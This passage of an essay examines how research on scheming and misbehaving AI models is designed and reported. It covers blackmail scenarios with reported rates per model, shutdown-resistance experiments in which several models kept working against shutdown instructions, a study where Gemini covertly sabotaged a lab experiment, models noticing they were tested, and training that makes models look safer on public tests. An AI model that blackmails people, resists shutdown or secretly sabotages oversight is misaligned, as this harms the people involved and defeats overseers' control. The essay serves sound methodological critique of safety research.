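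Researchers who study scheming have accepted some of this criticism. One who worked on several of the criticized papers agrees that controls are essential for claims about how likely a model is to misbehave, since a prompt can make a model show almost any tendency. But he argues that controls matter less in red-teaming, where a single counterexample can disprove a claim such as "this model always follows its rules". Marius Hobbhahn says in the talk *Can you just train models not to scheme?* that current models don't really pursue coherent goals across situations. His team measures covert actions as a simpler stand-in for the scheming it expects from future systems.

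These replies are reasonable for the narrower claims, but they don't justify language suggesting that today's models have settled plans, which Summerfield and colleagues quote from several papers. They recommend only that researchers who publish striking examples also say how often the behavior occurred and under what circumstances.

### Blackmail before and after new training

In Anthropic's best-known scenario, a model acting as a company's email assistant learns that an executive plans to replace it and is having an affair. Fortune (2025) reported blackmail rates for five models, from 79% for DeepSeek-R1 to 96% for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The rates are high for models from several companies, so luck in the sampling can't explain them.

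But the scenario left the models few other options. In a summary quoted by Willison, Anthropic wrote that models from all developers resorted to harmful acts in at least some cases "when that was the only way" to avoid replacement or achieve their goals. Summerfield and colleagues object that such a setup reveals little about how often models would do this in real use. Anthropic acknowledged that the setup was artificial, and Fortune quotes it calling a related scenario, in which a model could let an executive die, "extremely contrived".

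Later models do much better on the same test. Anthropic says in heise's *Anthropic finds answer* that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reran the blackmail scenario and one about corporate espionage on models from several companies. The models clearly refused to take part in the espionage. A length limit cut off some of the blackmail answers, but these were also heading towards refusal.

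A perfect score on a famous test can make a model look safer than it is. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) disclose in *Teaching Claude Why* that Anthropic trained Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 on invented scenarios similar to the test. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell to nearly zero, but in situations unlike the training scenarios it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. *Narration-of-Thought* concludes that a real test now needs harder and less public scenarios.

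Kutasov and colleagues also experimented on the older Claude Sonnet 4, whose misbehavior rate averaged 22% across three such tests. Training on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in similar scenarios lowered this only to 15%, while examples that also explained the ethical reasons lowered it to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the assistant advised users about their own ethical dilemmas, worked equally well and gave better results on a broader assessment. Since these conversations didn't resemble the tests, their effect is better evidence that the model's behavior had improved in general.

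Small details of a scenario can also change how often a model misbehaves. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude. A researcher who tries many versions of a story could therefore raise the rate without changing the moral choice the model faces.

### Clearer shutdown instructions

The shutdown experiments show how much a finding can depend on the wording of a prompt. In the largest study, described in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026), Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of math problems and announced partway through that requesting the next problem would shut the model down. A model counted as resisting if it managed to answer later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88 to 95% of runs.

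The researchers then told the models to allow the shutdown. Resistance fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the prompt said that this instruction took priority over all others, Grok 4's rate also fell to 2%.

A Google DeepMind team also told the models how to comply, which was to keep requesting the next problem. According to Thorstad, this eliminated resistance in all three models tested, even when the team told them that a more capable system would replace them. The team developed the wording on Gemini 2.5 Pro and then tried it on o3 and o4-mini, which was sensible because revising a prompt until the behavior disappears is also a form of selection.

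The retests confirmed that several models avoided shutdown when it conflicted with their assigned task. But they weakened the explanation that the models wanted to survive, because a clearer instruction easily removed the behavior, which shouldn't happen if survival were a strong motive. The retests don't show that the behavior is harmless, though, because people often give unclear instructions.

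Thorstad adds that nothing harmful depended on the shutdown in this study and that one task can't support broad conclusions. He also argues that the problem is largely limited to Grok 4. That is true for the prompts that asked for compliance, but with the original prompt the three most capable models each resisted shutdown most of the time.

### Why search for rare failures?

If researchers measured only typical behavior, they would miss most rare failures. Searching for failures can find some of them before millions of people use the model. Leaving striking cases out of the literature because they are unrepresentative would create the opposite bias, making models look safer than they are.

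The blackmail scenario shows that even a contrived test can be useful. Anthropic investigated and found that Claude 4's safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, with hardly any examples of a model using tools such as email. This gap affected far more situations than the fictional one in the test.

Summerfield and colleagues accept that early publication is sometimes justified but reject a lower standard of evidence for frightening claims. A developer can follow both principles by treating a striking case as a reason to investigate and waiting for broader tests before estimating how common the behaviour is.

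Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) describe the cases in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* as early warning signs and say they deliberately looked for interesting failures. In one scenario, an AI agent at a research lab objects to an experiment that would remove a model's ability to report on itself. They developed the scenario mainly on Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then ran it 20 times on each of 12 models.

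Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of its 20 runs (95% interval 34 to 74%). Kimi K2.6 acted covertly once. The other ten models never did, including Opus 4.5, although the researchers had developed the scenario partly on it. With only 20 runs each, any of these ten could still have a true rate of covert action of up to 14%. Open interference was much more common. Every model except Gemini changed or blocked the experiment without permission in some runs and told the team.

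Lynch and colleagues warn that the scenario may happen to elicit this behavior from Gemini, and that other versions might have elicited it from other models. They also explain how they chose the transcript they quote. Gemini said in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test, so they picked one of the four runs in which it committed sabotage without saying so. A reader who saw only that transcript might have taken it for Gemini's usual behavior.

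### Results that nobody publishes

Lynch and colleagues published all 240 transcripts, so we know that ten models showed no covert sabotage. To estimate how often models misbehave across scenarios, we would also need to know how many other scenarios researchers tried and dropped because nothing happened.

Suppose researchers test 100 scenarios, and the behavior they are looking for really occurs in ten. If their tests detect 80% of the real cases and raise a false alarm in 5% of the others, they will get eight true findings and four or five false ones. If they publish only those, more than a third of the published findings will be false, and readers won't learn about the 87 or so scenarios where the tests found nothing.

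We don't know how many safety tests end this way. The ape research suggests that researchers may keep quiet to protect their funding, since funders withdrew from the whole field after Terrace published his negative results. Withholding results can also make AI look safer, because a company testing its own model has an incentive to announce the clean results and hold back the alarming ones. Registering scenarios in advance and publishing every outcome would help with both problems. Researchers could still search freely for new failures, as long as they reported how many versions they had tried and measured the failure rate on held-out scenarios.
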